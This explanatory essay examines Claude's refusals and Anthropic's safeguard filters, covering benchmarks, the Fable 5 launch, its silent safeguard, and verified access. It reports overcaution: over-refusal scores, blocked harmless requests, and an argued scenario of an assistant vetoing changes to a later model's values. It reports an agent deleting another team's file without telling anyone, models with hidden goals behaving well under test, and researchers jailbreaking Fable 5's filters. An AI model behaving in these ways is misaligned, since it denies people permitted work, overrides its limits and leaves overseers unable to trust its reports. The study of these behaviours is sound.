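Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score, 14.1, and the highest over-refusal score of any model tested, 21.8, which fits Claude's reputation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 for risk and only 1.4 for over-refusal. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78.1, and refused almost no harmless prompts. Among these three models, lower risk came with more over-refusal, but OpenAI's o1 scored fairly low on both. Its risk score was 21.7, about 8 points above Claude's, and its over-refusal score was 5.2, less than a quarter of Claude's. Whether Claude's extra caution was worth it depends on what those 8 points consisted of. Claude struck the better balance if they included steps towards a biological weapon, but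 o1 may have done so if they were mostly details useful for fraud.

All four models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. Claude looks like one of the best of the four on risk and the worst on over-refusal, a difference that a single number would have hidden.

Even a carefully written set of prompts leaves things out. A model tested only in English on American examples might behave differently elsewhere. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses the same paired design for 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, with versions set in the United States and South Korea, to separate the effect of language from that of local setting. OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT prompts is closer to what people ask, but outsiders can't run it on Claude, and severe misuse is probably too rare to appear often in any random sample.

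These tests don't seem to need representative prompts to compare models, as long as every model gets the same ones. Car makers crash cars into walls at set speeds, and the results help buyers compare cars even though few real accidents happen that way. But a refusal rate can't be used to estimate how much harm the refusals prevented.

### Which kind of safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised a broader doubt by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. It found that many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

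The criticism probably applies more to over-refusal than to refusals of harmful requests. A more capable model should recognise harmless uses of alarming words more often, even without special effort by its developer. Whether a model refuses harmful requests depends more on what its developer wants. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer and more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its risk score on *FORTRESS* was more than four times as high.

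Refusals also address only one kind of danger, that a person will use the model to do harm. The summary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three threats that Anthropic considered in its August 2026 risk report. One is the production of chemical and biological weapons, where refusals plainly matter. The others are risks from automating AI research and "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk is low partly because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and monitoring would probably limit the damage. A model's record of refusing harmful requests doesn't show whether any of these claims is true.

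METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR said that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

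One Gray Swan test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

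Nobody in the file-store case asked for anything harmful, so there was no request to refuse. Models that do better on one of the two kinds of safety may still tend to do better on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order for resisting chemical and biological jailbreaks as for not cheating. But with only three models, two of them from one company, this could easily be a coincidence.

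### Refusals as practice and refusals as a danger

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that a model should refuse to help make and spread smallpox but should help a student in a graduate virology class, and that it was hard to get both right at once. Correcting one behavior in a model tends to change others in unintended ways. He saw this as an early form of the problem of controlling much more powerful systems, and thought that developers who learned to limit both harmful help and needless refusals now would be better prepared for it.

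On this view, a low rate of both errors is evidence of the developer's skill, and refusing more is no achievement in itself. Mistakes about smallpox and virology homework are relatively easy to see, because a tester can write the prompt, read the reply and correct the training. But a model with hidden goals might behave well whenever it detected a test. Anthropic now reports low rates of both errors, yet METR's reviewers still could not confidently rule out misalignment. Reducing these errors may be useful practice, but it has not yet solved the harder problem of detecting hidden goals.

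The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues in a 2026 LessWrong post, "Refusals that could become catastrophic", that some refusals are dangerous in themselves. This could happen in AI research, where developers increasingly rely on models to test and train other models, and some of that work looks sinister out of context. For example, researchers may need a model that has learned to deceive so they can test whether a monitoring system works. An assistant that refuses to help build one has over-refused, and a flaw could go undetected as a result. It would be worse if the assistant refused to help change a later model's values because it disapproved of the change. If the developers could no longer do the work without it, refusing would give the assistant a veto over how they correct their own systems.

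Training a model never to refuse such work would create a different risk, because someone who stole the model, or an employee acting alone, could use it to build a system with dangerous goals. The developer would have to tell legitimate research from sabotage, often from requests that look much the same.

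## Safety, commerce or branding: the dispute over Claude's filters

Claude's refusals affect Anthropic's sales and reputation as well as safety, and critics have questioned the company's motives both when Claude refuses a lot and when Anthropic makes it refuse less. Some see the refusals as a way to advertise Anthropic as the responsible AI company. Others think Anthropic reduces them to satisfy paying customers and presents the change as technical progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic mainly wants fewer mistakes, because refusing a harmless request loses business without protecting anyone.

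### The two charges

Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. It has built much of its public identity on putting safety first, as Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), and it filed confidentially to go public shortly before releasing Fable 5 in June.

One critic came close to the advertising charge in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, The Register's article on that release. Devon, who withheld his surname, founded Abliteration.ai, a service that helps people remove models' guardrails, so his business depends on people wanting fewer refusals. He said Anthropic was making "a big bet on their brand", expecting people to trust it enough to put up with refusals. On his account, refusals use up goodwill instead of creating it, so they would be poor advertising. Devon also saw some marketing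 hype in the big AI companies' warnings, though he accepted that some concerns were legitimate.

Anthropic's marketing gives the opposite charge some support. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) carries the company's launch announcement, which gives "Fewer Refusals" its own heading alongside speed, vision and accuracy. Anthropic said there that earlier models' unnecessary refusals suggested a lack of contextual understanding, so it presented the reduction as a gain in intelligence. It also said that all three Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often, although only Opus clearly improved on XSTest. Anthropic seems to have overstated the improvement, but that doesn't show that it lowered its standards to please customers.

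In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with lower costs and less sensitive filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* described the changes as an effort to retain customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters. Axios treated the changes as a sensible response to complaints and did not accuse Anthropic of trading safety for sales.

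### How a safeguard filter works

The complaints of 2023 were mostly about what the model itself wrote, while most of those in 2026 were about safeguard filters, which are separate, smaller AI systems. A filter scores how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a prohibited category. If the score passes a threshold, the system either blocks the answer or falls back to a weaker model. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

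Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a mildly disguised harmful request is less likely to succeed. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Some filters work in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and passes anything suspicious to a second model to check. The checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so a document that accompanies a harmless question can trigger a fallback.

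Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless sessions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and that a filter flags 95% of those and 4% of the rest. It triggers in about 4% of all sessions, stopping 95 harmful ones and interrupting 39,996 harmless ones. Only about one in 420 flagged sessions is harmful.

Anthropic could reduce the false alarms either by raising the threshold or by building a filter that distinguishes the two kinds of session better. These invented figures show the difference:

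| | Harmful sessions stopped (of 100) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 39,996 |
| Same filter, higher threshold | 70 | 5,999 |
| Better filter | 95 | 5,999 |

Both changes cut false alarms by 85%, so announcing that figure would be accurate in either case. Raising the threshold would be a commercial concession because it lets 25 more harmful sessions through, while the better filter serves customers without reducing safety. Outsiders need to know how many harmful requests the filter caught before and after the change to tell which one was made.

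### The Fable 5 launch

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its first Mythos-class model from the public because the model was skilled at hacking. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users were told when this happened. Anthropic admitted at the launch that the filters were stricter than ideal, but argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal.

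Users complained at once. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a fallback at the start of almost every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Because this happened across his account, the trigger was probably something else the filter was reading, not the greeting. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said the filter flagged the word "cancer", and another user reported that Fable 5 wouldn't help edit a résumé for a security architect. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks.

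Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The Register noted that earlier releases had also annoyed security researchers. Neither those complaints nor the bug reports about Fable 5 include a refusal rate. Anthropic's figure, under 5% of sessions, isn't a false-alarm rate, because it also counts correct interventions and one session can contain many requests. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The Register asked for a count of refusals.

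Refusal rates also vary widely between users, which an average doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. Biologists were refused far more often, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

In 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for an earlier model, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow filter was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed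 specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful in designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. When it detected such work, it made the model's answers less useful without telling the user. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal processing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed the practice in a 319-page system card but not in the launch post, an omission that *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) calls "quite misleading".

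Many AI researchers were furious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert described a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views, and objected instead to the model becoming less capable without his being told.

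Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to hold back competitors, which is different from using it as advertising. A hidden safeguard makes little sense as advertising because people can't see it. It would help Anthropic keep its lead, but that doesn't prove this was the motive. The company said it feared speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

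Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that if Anthropic sincerely wanted to slow frontier AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic's policy did the reverse. That is hard to defend as a way to slow AI development in general, but it could make sense if Anthropic's safeguards are better than its competitors'. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's judgement of itself and its rivals.

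Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible filter has to be robust because attackers can test it repeatedly to find its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filters. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

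The explanation is plausible, but the same post raises a problem with it. If secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, it isn't clear why Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater. Secrecy also prevents users from reporting false alarms, which are annoying but can be corrected if the company hears about them.

### Pressure from the government

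On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

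Anthropic described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so the new filter probably added little protection. The filter may have helped get the product back on sale, though Anthropic didn't describe it as a condition for that. If it did help, commercial interest led to more refusals, which wouldn't follow from either of the original charges.

At least one user suspected that the effects went further. *I used to love Claude* (Android Authority, 2026) describes Sonnet 5 refusing to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims, then accepting the same prompts in a new conversation. Its writer guessed that Anthropic had tightened its models generally to satisfy the government, but the only evidence was the timing. Claude pushed back in one of about half a dozen later chats.

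### Better filters or looser rules?

On August 7, Anthropic said it had reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new data. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks.

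In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the 85% figure, this time for the fall in how often the filter flagged harmless medical and elementary biology questions. The August claim was broader and covered all biology fallbacks. The improvement predates Fable 5.1, so it was not a benefit of the new model.

The biology change looks more like a better filter than a higher threshold, because Anthropic describes retraining the filter to make finer distinctions. But it said only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, without saying how often, which is consistent with a small rise in missed harmful requests. The old filter was also easy to improve on because it blocked almost everything.

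Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules would now go through, which reduces interventions without making the filter more accurate. The new rule may well be better, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, but adopting it meant accepting more risk in return for more usefulness. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of the rule change from that of technical improvements.

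Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card defines a false positive as a use that the filter "is not intended to block". A vaccine researcher's legitimate work therefore doesn't count as a false positive if it falls in a restricted category. According to the same document, Fable 5.1's cyber filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Anthropic could show that it had improved safety and usefulness together by running the old and new filters on the same hidden set of harmful, dual-use and harmless requests, and letting an outside group publish the results for each. The charge that Anthropic made a commercial concession would look weak if the new filter caught as many harmful requests while flagging fewer harmless ones, and stronger if it missed more harmful requests. Anthropic commissioned outside attempts to break Fable 5.1's cyber filters and reported no evidence of a critical-severity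 jailbreak. That is reassuring about determined attacks, but it doesn't show whether the new filter missed more ordinary harmful requests than the old one.

### One model, two products

On November 9 Anthropic released its latest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are built on the same model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so any difference in what the two will answer comes from how Anthropic has deployed the model. The filters can also change while the model stays the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable 5 launched, but that Fable answered it normally by the time the article came out.

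A Fable fallback is therefore poor evidence of the model's own caution. Someone who gets past the filters reaches a Mythos-class model, although Anthropic also trains that model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

When Opus answers a flagged request, the user loses only the difference between Opus's answer and Fable's. This limits both the harm a fallback does and the harm it prevents. For "What is protein?" the difference is close to nothing, so the fallback is silly but does little harm. The difference could be large for a scientist designing a new drug, and just as large for someone designing a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to distinguish such research from an attempt to make a poison.

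### Verified access

Anthropic has responded by checking the person as well as the request. In 2025 it was already exempting some users from its filters after manually vetting their organisations and security practices, according to its report on its safeguards. It now runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which approved organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Amodei compared this with the rules drug companies follow when handling dangerous biological materials (Financial News, 2026).

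The comparison is reasonable for a large drug company, which already has people to deal with such rules, but less so for a small software business. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to submit identity documents, give up any special data-retention terms and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to confirm and fix the flaw.

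Õunapuu argues that criminals will do the same, so the filters mainly hinder defenders. He is probably right about easy flaws like his, and Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique support this. The argument is weaker for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out. He also suspects that Anthropic might want regulation to protect it from competitors before its public share sale, but he offers no evidence.

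Verification is most useful where the work is dangerous, the model is much better than the alternatives, and the legitimate users belong to institutions that Anthropic can check. Advanced virology meets these conditions much better than fixing a bug in one's own website. Location can also limit access. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so researchers elsewhere had to wait, however good their credentials were.
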